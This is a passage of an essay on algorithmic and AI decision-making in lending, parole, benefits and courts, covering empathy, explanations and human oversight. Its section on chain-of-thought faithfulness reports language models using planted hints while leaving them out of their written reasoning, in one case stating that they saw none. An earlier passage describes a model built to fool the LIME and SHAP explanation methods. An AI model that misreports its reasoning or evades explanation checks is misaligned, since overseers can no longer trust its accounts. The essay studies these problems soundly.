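Not every institution can give the lender's answer. A university investigating cheating, or a benefits office penalising a claimant for missing an appointment, is deciding whether someone is at fault. That depends partly on the person's excuse, so a system that ignores excuses is not assessing fault, however accurate its predictions are. Parole falls in between, because the board considers both the risk of a new crime and how the prisoner has used his time in prison.

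### Whether excuses need a person

The psychologist Paul Bloom, whom D'Cruz and colleagues quote, objects that empathy is a poor guide to moral decisions. He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person, neglects everyone else, and is insensitive to how many people are affected. D'Cruz and colleagues also cite research that found people empathise more readily with members of their own group. They agree that empathy shouldn't guide the distribution of disaster relief, but they think its focus on one person is exactly what is needed to decide whether a particular person deserves trust.

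This answers the complaint about numbers well, but not the complaint about partiality. If a loan officer readily imagines the life of an applicant who went to his old school but struggles to imagine GH's, he will find more excuses for the applicant who needs them less. D'Cruz and colleagues admit that empathy can be biased and that software will often forecast better. They mention a model with two inputs, age and missed court dates, that predicted who would fail to appear in court better than almost any bail judge. They claim that recognising excuses is worth some loss of accuracy, but they do not say how much.

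Also, an institution that insists on a human decider may not get an empathetic one. GH's sympathetic reader was a newspaper columnist with no say over her mortgage. The software should be compared with staff in banks and benefits offices, who have targets to meet and long queues.

Rules can also allow for excuses. A credit agency could remove defaults from the files of people with a documented history of domestic abuse. D'Cruz and colleagues consider this and reply that someone with moral understanding has to decide that the rule should change. They are right, but this shows only that people must write the rules, not that a person must hear every case. A rule would also treat everyone in GH's position alike, whichever employee handled the case. Rules work less well for excuses that nobody has thought of or that leave no documents. A woman whose partner controls her money and her post may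 have no police report to send. The argument for a human decision-maker is therefore strongest for people whose circumstances the rules do not cover, and an institution could address much of it by letting them appeal to someone with the power to make an exception.

The fifth step has aged worst. In 2022 D'Cruz and colleagues considered systems that find patterns in data, and hybrids that add logical reasoning. They did not foresee that general language models would soon be able to read a letter like GH's, pick out the abuse and the diverted maternity pay, and explain why she was not to blame. Such a model can take the excuse into account even if it wouldn't improve a forecast, because the model isn't being used to make one.

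The paper discusses chatbots that appear to share people's emotions, and objects that only real empathy gives people grounds to trust a judgement of their character. How much this matters depends on the job. Somebody who wants to be understood may reasonably feel cheated by an imitation. A system that looks for excuses for someone's conduct only has to identify the right ones and give them the right weight, which it could do without feeling anything. As D'Cruz and colleagues describe it, taking another person's perspective mostly means understanding her reasons, which is the part of empathy that software can most plausibly imitate.

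It is still easier for a model to name an excuse than to weigh it. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 language models played jurors in controversial criminal cases in which the defendant had a plausible justification. Wu kept the basic facts of each case the same and varied the defendant's background, the emotion in his statement and the juror's political outlook, which produced 432,000 decisions. Emotional pleas could lead to harsher verdicts, perhaps because the simulated jurors treated them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. A juror's assigned ideology also strongly affected the severity of the verdict. Wu notes that human juries show many of the same patterns, so this doesn't make the models worse than people, but a defendant with a good excuse could still lose by sounding upset. A model also has only the information it is given, and it could prompt GH to explain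 why she had missed the payments only if the lender had set it up to do so.

D'Cruz has since taken a more favorable view of machines that imitate empathy. Festor and colleagues cite "In praise of empathic AI", a 2024 paper he wrote with Bloom and two others, for the idea that such systems could offer support where human empathy is scarce. But comforting people is a different task from judging them, and most research on AI and empathy has dealt with comfort or advice.

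### Chatbots that sound kinder than doctors

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' and health workers' replies to real patients' questions. In 13 of the studies, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathetic than the health workers; the other two both concerned dermatology. The researchers pooled the 13 studies with suitable data and found that chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which they equate to about two points on a ten-point scale. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the average chatbot reply would score higher than about 81% of the human ones.

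The result is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 97% of the variation in their results, so the average may not describe any particular clinic. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy, typically a single question with a scale from 1 to 5. The review rated the risk of bias as serious in six studies and moderate in the rest. All the pooled studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and newer models may well write better. The raters judged only written text, and they were observers, such as clinicians, students or people standing in for patients, who had not asked the questions themselves.

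Doctors are also not at their best in written replies. One study in the review took its questions from an online forum, and raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. In *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025), Jeremy Howick, an author of the review, attributes part of the gap to working conditions. He writes that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and records, and that at least a third of GPs worldwide report burnout. None of the 15 studies measured harm, he notes, so a warm reply that missed a warning sign could still have scored well.

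People's ratings also depend on who they think wrote the reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by AI. Some were told that a person had written the reply, and others that AI had. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a person had written them. Ratings fell if participants even suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI. Believing that a person wrote the reply made more difference when the reply expressed shared feeling and care than when it showed understanding. This makes sense if people accept that a machine can understand their problem but doubt that it cares.

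Festor and colleagues found a much smaller penalty. In two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, people rated advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. They preferred GPT-4's advice to advice from people and thought it showed more understanding and concern, regardless of how it was labelled. The two sources did not differ significantly on emotional empathy. The label made no significant difference in the first experiment. In the second, the researchers made the label more prominent, and advice labelled as AI scored lower for overall quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of 5) and emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41).

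The two teams may disagree because they gave their participants different tasks. Rubin's participants had shared something painful and were reading a reply to it, while Festor's were judging advice to a stranger. Festor and colleagues had also selected the texts that earlier readers found most human-sounding, and measured each kind of empathy with one question. A person waiting to hear about her own benefits or parole is more like Rubin's participants than Festor's. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds that people still tend to prefer human empathy, even when they rate the AI's words more highly or have to wait longer for a person to respond.

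None of this tests whether a chatbot would make good decisions. Empathy ratings measure how a message strikes readers, and a kindly worded decision can still be wrong. Suppose GH's bank had used a chatbot to refuse her. It might have told her that it was sorry about her difficulties and that the wait for a home must be hard, and earned five out of five for empathy while leaving the default on her file. To test decisions, researchers would need a set of cases with excuses that experts had agreed on beforehand, including some excuses that were missing from the files. They could then compare how often human officials and a model found the excuses, how often they accepted bad ones, and whether they changed the outcome when they should have.

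### Judges, language models and sympathy

Experiments on legal decisions come closer to this, because they measure what the decider does. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Across four versions of the case, the defendant was one of two men whose personal characteristics were legally irrelevant, and a rather weak precedent supported either him or the prosecution. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors surveyed by the researchers had expected the precedent to matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character.

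Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Unlike the 31 judges, it followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. A group of 91 students from elite American law schools had done the same in Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), which compared them with the judges. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to take sympathy into account. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), it sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

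The evidence for the human half of this comparison is weaker than it looks, because 31 judges over four versions leaves about eight for each. Klerman and Spamann (2022) had 61 federal judges decide a car accident case in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. They found no evidence that sympathy made a difference, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Other experiments did find an effect of sympathy. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz asked 339 legal practitioners to interpret ambiguous rules, such as whether leaving containers of drinking water in the open counts as littering. Some read that the water was for hikers and others that it was for drug smugglers. Sympathy affected the answers in two of Katz's four cases, and had less effect on people instructed to follow the plain meaning of the text. Sympathy probably influences judges in some kinds of case, but these studies don't show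 how often it changes real rulings.

The finding about language models has held up better. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. In these cases, applying a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular situation. People tended to balance the two, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, describes a similar result for contracts. People sometimes waived their rights or shared a loss when the other party was in real hardship, whereas GPT-4o almost never shared losses and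 treated strict enforcement as correct. All these models have successors, to which the results may not apply.

Whether being unmoved by sympathy is a fault or a merit depends largely on what the judge has to decide. In *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015), judges had to say whether a man who pasted a fake visa into his real passport had forged an identity document. *Emotional Influences on Judges*, the researchers' blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that 44% of the judges found him guilty of forgery if he had come to earn money for his sick daughter, compared with 60% if he was hunting a man who had stolen from a drug cartel. His motive has no bearing on what counts as forgery, so a judge who lets it affect the answer is applying different laws to different people. In such a case, the model's indifference would be an improvement.

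Sympathy can also lead judges to favour some groups over others. In another experiment by Wistrich and colleagues, Minnesota judges set punitive damages against a company that had poisoned a farmer by dumping waste in his lake, and they awarded 50% more when the company came from neighbouring Wisconsin. The researchers suspect that race, gender and religion have larger effects than a company's home state.

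Sentencing the same forger would be different, because the law tells judges to consider a defendant's background. His daughter's illness would then be a reason for mercy, and a model that treated it as irrelevant would be making a legal mistake. Denny Chin, an American appeals judge whom Wistrich and colleagues quote, drew much the same line in an essay on empathy in sentencing, where he wrote that empathy should play no role in determining what the law is. The legal scholar Terry Maroney objects that the experiments in *Why Choose?* show only how a general liking or dislike sways rulings, not the wider influence of judges' emotions. If so, they don't show how rulings are affected by understanding a defendant's reasons, which is different from liking him.

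Posner goes further and suggests that the judges' departures from strict law may reflect wisdom that students and machines lack. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture in April 2026, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The comparison doesn't prove much by itself. Judges have more experience than students, but experience can also teach bad habits. In the war crimes case the judges did not give their real reasons, or perhaps did not know them, and it is hard to call a practice wise if nobody will defend it in writing. Posner also described experiments on choosing which state's law should govern a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake.

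Equity, the adjustment of a rule to a case it fits badly, is easier to defend than sympathy for a likeable defendant, because a judge can state the reason and apply it to the next case. The models' behaviour looks like a weakness here, because a court that told a model to follow the law would get too little mercy, and one that told it to do justice might get rulings with no basis in law. But mercy has drawbacks for other people. Katz and Feldman, in *The Promise and Perils of Empathy in Contracts*, argue that empathy between contracting parties can spread losses fairly and reduce litigation, but can also encourage inefficient behaviour.

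Consistency is the models' clearest advantage. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model it tested proposed sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This would help a defendant who might otherwise be assigned a harsh judge. The study also calls this closeness a sign of accuracy, which is more doubtful. Suppose five judges would give an offender two, three, four, five and six years. Their average is four, and they are on average 1.2 years away from it. A model that proposed four and a half years would be only half a year away, simply because it chose a middling sentence. If the offender had an excuse that only the most lenient judge noticed, two years might have been right.

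### Being heard

People may value a hearing even when it doesn't change the result. Research on procedural justice, or how fair people think an authority's way of making decisions is, began with human authorities. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the target was set, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand found the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still found it fairer than those who never spoke. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews with people in Chicago about their dealings with police and courts, found that people's views of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they got what they wanted. Interviews like these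 can't rule out that people who already respected the courts remembered their hearings more favorably.

It is less clear that the listener has to be human. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested this by having Americans read about cases before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret. They seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, not because they doubted that an AI judge would understand the litigant. However, they were reading about other people's cases and might feel differently about losing their own.

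Festor and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2024) in which people wrote about a difficult situation of their own and then read a reply. Chatbot replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, as long as they believed a person had written the reply. So a machine's reply can give people much of the experience of being heard, but they lose some of it when they know the source. An office that hid the source to keep this benefit would be deceiving the people it serves.

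The result for the students who spoke too late also suggests a danger. If people find a decision fairer because they had a chance to speak, even when nobody could act on what they said, an institution can gain their acceptance without listening to them. A human official who cannot change a score can produce this effect as easily as a chatbot. Calvin Alexander might have felt better if someone from the Louisiana parole board had spent an hour with him, but under the 2024 law his moderate rating would still have barred him from parole.

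In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a hearing before the state ends their benefits, so that a family would not lose its income by mistake. Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, later credited the decision to empathy for people in that position, as Wistrich and colleagues recount. The resulting rule is general, so it also protects claimants whose officials feel no empathy for them.

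## Reasons, explanations and the chance to contest

The hearing guaranteed by *Goldberg v. Kelly* would be of little use to a family that did not know why the state wanted to stop its benefits. People can answer a case against them only if someone tells them what it is. According to premise 4 of the argument for deployment, nobody owes decision subjects reasons the system cannot give, so a bank or parole board may rely on a black box without explaining its decisions further.

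### What deciders owe the people they judge

The opposite view, the Explainability Thesis, is that in many contexts decision-makers ought not to base their treatment of people on the outputs of black boxes. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl (2023) defend this kind of position in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*. They argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. Some of these duties are practical and others are epistemic, meaning they concern what one believes and on what evidence.

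Suppose a loan officer is deciding on a woman's application. He has a practical duty to give proper weight to her interests and to the facts for and against her, and an epistemic duty to form his opinion of her carefully, from relevant evidence. If he has only a refusal from a black box, he can't tell whether it came from her debts, her postcode or a typing error, so he doesn't know whether he has a good reason to turn her down. On this account, he fails her when he decides, even if she never asks why, and a later letter of explanation would not put that right.

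Grant and colleagues treat such a failure as a weighty reason against using an opaque system, though other considerations might outweigh it. The officer's best defence is the system's record. If 95 of every 100 people it rejects would have defaulted, he has some evidence about this applicant. But he has the same evidence about everyone with her score, and nothing that would help him notice if she were one of the other five. How serious that is depends partly on whether he would notice even if he could see the system's reasons.

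In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue that an institution with power over people's lives has to guard against arbitrary decisions. They distinguish two kinds of arbitrariness, following Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision may be inconsistent, so that the result depends on who handles the file or on which day. Or the rule may have no good reason behind it, even if people apply it consistently, as when a coach picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes.

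The duty is strictest for public bodies, because someone claiming benefits cannot apply to a competing office. This is why American law often requires government rules to have a rational basis. Companies are mostly free to make arbitrary decisions, though few people would accept an employer who hired by tossing a coin.

Software largely removes inconsistency. A predictive model can also be defended against the second charge, because it uses a fact only to the extent that the fact predicts the outcome. But that may not be enough. In the running team example, suppose the only local shop sells small shoes in red and large ones in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Shoe colour then predicts speed quite reliably until the shop changes its stock. A coach who can read the rule will see this danger, but a coach who receives only a list of names will not.

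### Accuracy first

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the best-known case for putting accuracy ahead of explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. They could not fully explain how aspirin worked in its early decades, and they still cannot fully explain how lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, works. *“Just” accuracy?*, which disputes part of his argument, quotes his remark that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". He argues that patients need careful evidence that the treatment or test does what its makers claim.

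An explanation can even do harm by making a bad treatment look sensible. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that these were killing them. A randomised trial then found that two of the drugs raised the death rate. London also argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prognosis and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. A doctor who rejects a tool because she can't understand how it works may well be replacing it with her own less accurate judgement.

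His argument is very strong for a cancer scan. If a black box finds 920 of every 1,000 cancers and a system that explains itself finds 880, with the same number of false alarms (invented figures), then choosing the second system means 40 more people miss an early diagnosis. A patient who doubts the result can contest it without the model's weights by asking for a biopsy. But the 40 extra diagnoses depend on doctors acting on the output, and *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* raises the possibility that clinicians will prefer a system they understand to a more accurate one they don't.

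Other medical decisions are less like the scan. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure demands explanations when a hospital allocates scarce resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses the withdrawal of treatment, where families often clash with doctors because nobody has made clear whether the reason is that the treatment cannot work or that the hospital needs the bed. A more accurate prognosis might make up for some opacity, but families still wouldn't know which reason applied.

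A refused parole is even less like the scan, because no biopsy can check the decision and the prisoner may have only the reasons to work with. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described one such case in 2017. New York's parole board had turned down Glenn Rodríguez the year before, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS gave him a high risk score. He found a wrong answer on his assessment form, but he could not show how much it had affected the score because the company kept its formula secret. A high average accuracy did not help him, since he was complaining about a single answer on his own form.

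Reasons would not have helped Calvin Alexander in the same way, because his score depended on a past he could not change. A full explanation would have given him grounds to challenge the rule, but no way to lower his score. Barocas and colleagues object that such rules leave people no way to affect what happens to them.

### Are people any easier to see into?

John Zerilli and three colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), reply that critics hold machines to a standard that no judge or loan officer could meet. People give reasons for their decisions, but hunches and first impressions strongly influence what they decide, and the reasons may be rationalisations. People are normally expected to state briefly the considerations that mattered most, not to describe what went on in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think the same should be enough from software.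 They worry that a stricter rule would keep the most powerful methods out of the fields that would benefit most.

Experiments support the claim that people overrate how well they understand each other. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues in which participants read about a person or an algorithm assessing a defendant's risk, an MRI scan or a job interview. In all three cases, participants felt they understood the person better than the algorithm. When other participants first had to explain how the decision would be made, their ratings of their own understanding fell for both, but more for the person, and in some cases the difference disappeared.

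Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests that opaque AI might earn the kind of deference people give to experts. She notes that most people cannot follow the reasoning of a structural engineer or a specialist doctor, yet still act responsibly in deferring to them. But other engineers can follow an engineer's reasoning and tell the public if it is bad, whereas there may be no one who can do this for a large neural network. Deference to the network would then have to rest entirely on testing or on its reliability.

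Two replies accept that people are opaque and still defend the double standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, says that human opacity is at least familiar. People's hidden processes evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, so their prejudices tend to be of known kinds. Models differ in their data, design and goals, so one may discriminate in a way nobody has thought to look for.

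Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that some failures can be understood only by looking at a system's design. When Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, a control system had pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high explains little. Investigators needed to know that the design relied on one sensor. Because engineers can change a design but not a brain, Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people bear more responsibility for the design. They add that in some networks the decisive feature is a mathematical combination of pixels that matches no human concept, so the system cannot provide even the short statement of reasons that Zerilli and colleagues would accept.

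The aircraft example shows that investigators and regulators need access to the design. It is weaker evidence that a passenger or a prisoner needs it. Zerilli later took a middle position in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, where he argues that everyday kinds of reasons will often be enough to justify an automated decision and considers when something deeper is necessary.

The best reply, to my reader's likely question of why a parole board's possibly insincere reasons are worth having, comes from Barocas and colleagues.

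Hiring, lending and benefits decisions usually belong to organisations with forms, rules and appeals rather than to one person's private judgement, and the software replaces these procedures. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg writes that organisations require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error".

A stated reason is useful on this view even if it isn't the whole truth about what moved the decider. When a Louisiana board member called Ray Soileau a danger to his family, his mother could respond. A lawyer could compare the reason with the record, or with what the board did in similar cases. The same standard can apply to people and machines. Patients accept a radiologist who can't quite say why a shadow looks wrong, because a biopsy will settle it, and they could accept a black box whose findings were checked the same way. A board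 member who refused parole without giving a reason would be open to the same objection as the software.

### One refused loan

Some kinds of explanation are more useful than others to the person affected. Suppose a bank starts every loan applicant at 700 points. It deducts 40 points for each missed payment in the past three years and one point for each percent of the applicant's card limit in use. It adds five points for each year at the current address, up to four years. The bank lends to applicants who score at least 600.

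A woman applies to the bank. She has lived at her address for one year and uses 60% of a £5,000 card limit. Her file shows two missed payments, but one of them belongs to a stranger with the same name. Her score is 700 − 80 − 60 + 5 = 565, and the bank refuses her. Without the stranger's missed payment, she would have scored 605.

| What the bank tells her | Can she find the error? | Can she change the result? |
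|---|---|---|
| How the system works: it scores repayment, card use and time at an address | Only if she also sees her file | Only by guessing what to improve |
| What produced her score: 80 points off for two missed payments, 60 off for card use, 5 added for her address | Yes, because she missed only one | Yes, by having the record corrected |
| What would have produced a different score: using 25% of her card limit | No | Yes, by paying off £1,750 |
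| Why the refusal is right: a quarter of borrowers below 600 fail to repay, and the bank loses money on them | Only if the bank also lists the facts it relied on | Perhaps, by disputing the rule |

The first row explains the system, and the next two explain one output. The third is true and gives her something to do, but it would lead her to find £1,750 that she never needed to pay. The last row is a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the decision is correct but may have little to do with how the software reached it. She could accept the explanation of the formula and still object that people who have recently moved don't deserve to lose points.

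In *Transparency As Design Publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019) propose that organisations publish a system's goals and a measure of how far it achieves them. This would help the public judge the bank's policy, but it wouldn't reveal the stranger's missed payment. For individual cases, *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* suggests that an explanation should cover the main factors, the factors that decided the result, or the reasons results diverge. According to the paper, explaining the entire process is neither feasible nor necessary.

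A black box rules out less of this than one might expect. The bank could show the applicant her file whatever model it used, and it could find the information in the third row by changing her card use and running the model again. The second row is harder to provide, because she would spot the mistake unaided among three inputs but would need to know which inputs mattered if there were several hundred.

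Some errors do not involve false entries. Barocas and colleagues describe an automated assessment of how much home care sick people needed. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for a person whose foot had been amputated. The answer was accurate in a sense but misleading, and the form had no place to record the amputation. To contest a decision like that, someone must be able to bring in information the designers did not ask for, and a person with authority must be willing to consider it.

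### When a simple model is as good

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this dispute is unnecessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) she argued that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which people can follow directly from input to output. The bank's formula is one example. If a simple model predicts as well as an opaque, complex one, using the complex one adds no accuracy and denies the people subject to the decision the chance to check it. She expects simple models to match complex ones often, because when an outcome is noisy, many different models fit the data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

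Her main example was the prediction of reoffending. An algorithm she helped develop produced a three-rule model for the COMPAS data from Florida. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rival to COMPAS mentioned earlier, which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published in 2018, used only age and number of previous convictions.

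These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they show only that one commercial product was no better than a very simple rule, and other systems might be. In a broader comparison in 2022, using data from Florida and Kentucky, Rudin and colleagues found that interpretable models again did about as well as black boxes, though models from one state did not perform well in the other.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven interpretable methods with seven standard ones on 20 sets of tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on small data sets.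 This result doesn't establish how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose on any particular task, but it makes it harder to assume that the loss is always zero.

Making a model interpretable seems more likely to reduce its accuracy when the data are images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Donnelly and colleagues (2024) built AsymMirai, a simplified version of Mirai, a network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. AsymMirai relies on differences between the left and right breast, which a radiologist can inspect. For cancer within a year, its AUC was 0.79, against 0.84 for Mirai. The researchers considered the two similar, and the margins of error overlapped. If the gap is real, AsymMirai wrongly ranks about five more of every hundred pairs made up of one patient who develops cancer in that time and one who doesn't.

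The accuracy-first argument is strongest for scans, where explanations are also least necessary. Parole and credit decisions mostly use tabular data. For these decisions, it is reasonable to expect an agency that wants a black box to show that it tried a simple model first and what it would lose by using the simple model.

### Explanations made afterwards

An organisation that keeps its black box can use another method to explain the output afterwards, which is called a post hoc explanation. A common technique makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows which facts seemed to matter for similar applicants.

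The formula approximates the model. Rudin points out that if it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in. The two can also agree while working differently. If poorer applicants live in certain districts, a formula based on income may reproduce the results of a model that uses postcodes.

An organisation could also exploit the technique. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built a model that classified real defendants by race. The altered copies that explanation methods rely on look slightly unlike real files, so the researchers added a component that detected the copies and applied a harmless rule to them. The explanations then mostly pointed to that rule. Loi and colleagues also worry that post hoc accounts may mislead the public about the values built into a model.

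*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can give clinicians a working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. This is plausible for a doctor who has the patient in front of her and can disregard a strange explanation. The refused borrower has no such check, so if the approximation leaves out the missed payment, she will not know to dispute it.

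Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text, called a chain of thought, does not always reflect what produced the answer. Researchers call it faithful when it does. To test this, they plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that suggests a particular option, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several such studies, in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. In one, by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints but used one anyway.

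In a benefits office, a caseworker might note that a claimant "seems evasive". The model could recommend refusal because of that note but cite only missing payslips in its explanation.

The size of the problem varies widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 openly available models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Such percentages also depend on how faithfulness is measured, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) indicates. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. This is somewhat reassuring for a long calculation of benefits, but less so for a judgement of character, which a model could produce without written steps.

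People rationalise too, as Zerilli and colleagues would point out. A model is easier to test than a parole board, though, because it can rerun a case with one fact changed and no memory of the first run. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes checks such as inserting a mistake into the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the fact given as decisive in the reasoning and running the case again. If the office added the missing payslips to the claimant's file and the model still recommended refusal, their absence did not decide the case, or at least not alone.

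## Whether human oversight catches the errors

A caseworker could check a refusal by changing the file and running the model again, but she would have to doubt the refusal first. Premise 5 of the argument for deployment, that human supervisors will catch the system's remaining errors, depends on her having that doubt. Agencies often respond to criticism of their software with this premise. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for instance, answered complaints about its benefit reviews partly by saying that its staff make every decision.

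### What a supervisor has to do

Consider again the claimant who missed an appointment at the benefits office because her son was in hospital. Suppose the software recommends cutting her payment and an official has to approve the cut. To prevent the mistake, he has to:

1. notice that this recommendation, among the many he approves, might be wrong;
2. find out about the hospital, which isn't in her file;
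3. judge correctly that it excuses her;
4. have the authority to reject the recommendation;
5. be able to reject it without suffering for it.

If any of these five steps fails, the mistake stands. An official who succeeded at each step four times out of five would prevent only about a third of such mistakes (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), assuming the failures are independent.

A human overseer may miss a system's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own evidence gives good reason not to. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants could neither identify an algorithm's incorrect recommendations nor improve them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Sele and Chugunova (2024) that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its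 recommendations were least accurate.

Even an alert official would have to phone the claimant to learn about the hospital, and his workload may not allow it.

People who do depart from a recommendation may also judge badly. Kentucky introduced a default bail decision based on risk scores, and Albright (2019) found that judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges who departed from a sentencing tool tended to give Black defendants longer sentences and young defendants shorter ones. The leniency towards young defendants is harder to call an error. It probably made the judges' decisions less accurate as predictions, because young people reoffend more, but many people think youth is a reason for mercy.

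Some officials have no authority to overrule the software. Louisiana's parole board, for example, is not allowed to hear a prisoner whom the software has rated a moderate risk. Officials who do have that authority may take a personal risk by using it. An official who approves a wrongful cut can say that he followed the system, while one who rejects a justified cut can point only to his own judgement. Incentives can also reduce deference to the system. In an experiment from 2000 by Skitka and colleagues, participants who were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Measuring staff by cases closed per hour gives them roughly the opposite incentive.

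### Reliable systems and complacent supervisors

Zerilli and colleagues, who argued that critics hold software to a stricter standard of transparency than they hold people, are much less optimistic about people's ability to supervise it. In another 2019 paper, they describe the "control problem". The more reliable a system becomes, the harder it is for its supervisor to stay attentive enough to take over when it fails. Their evidence comes mostly from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants, but they argue that software used in decisions about people will have the same effect.

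In her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because people do it less well, and then ask a person to check the result. She added that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, and that they lose skills they no longer use. Zerilli and colleagues put most weight on the supervisor's attitude. After a system has been right for a long time, the person in charge assumes that it will go on being right and turns to other work. An official who approves 60 cases an hour would encounter 20 errors an hour if the software were wrong in one case out of three, but only about one every three hours if it were wrong in one case out of 200. At the lower rate, he would have little reason to expect the next error.

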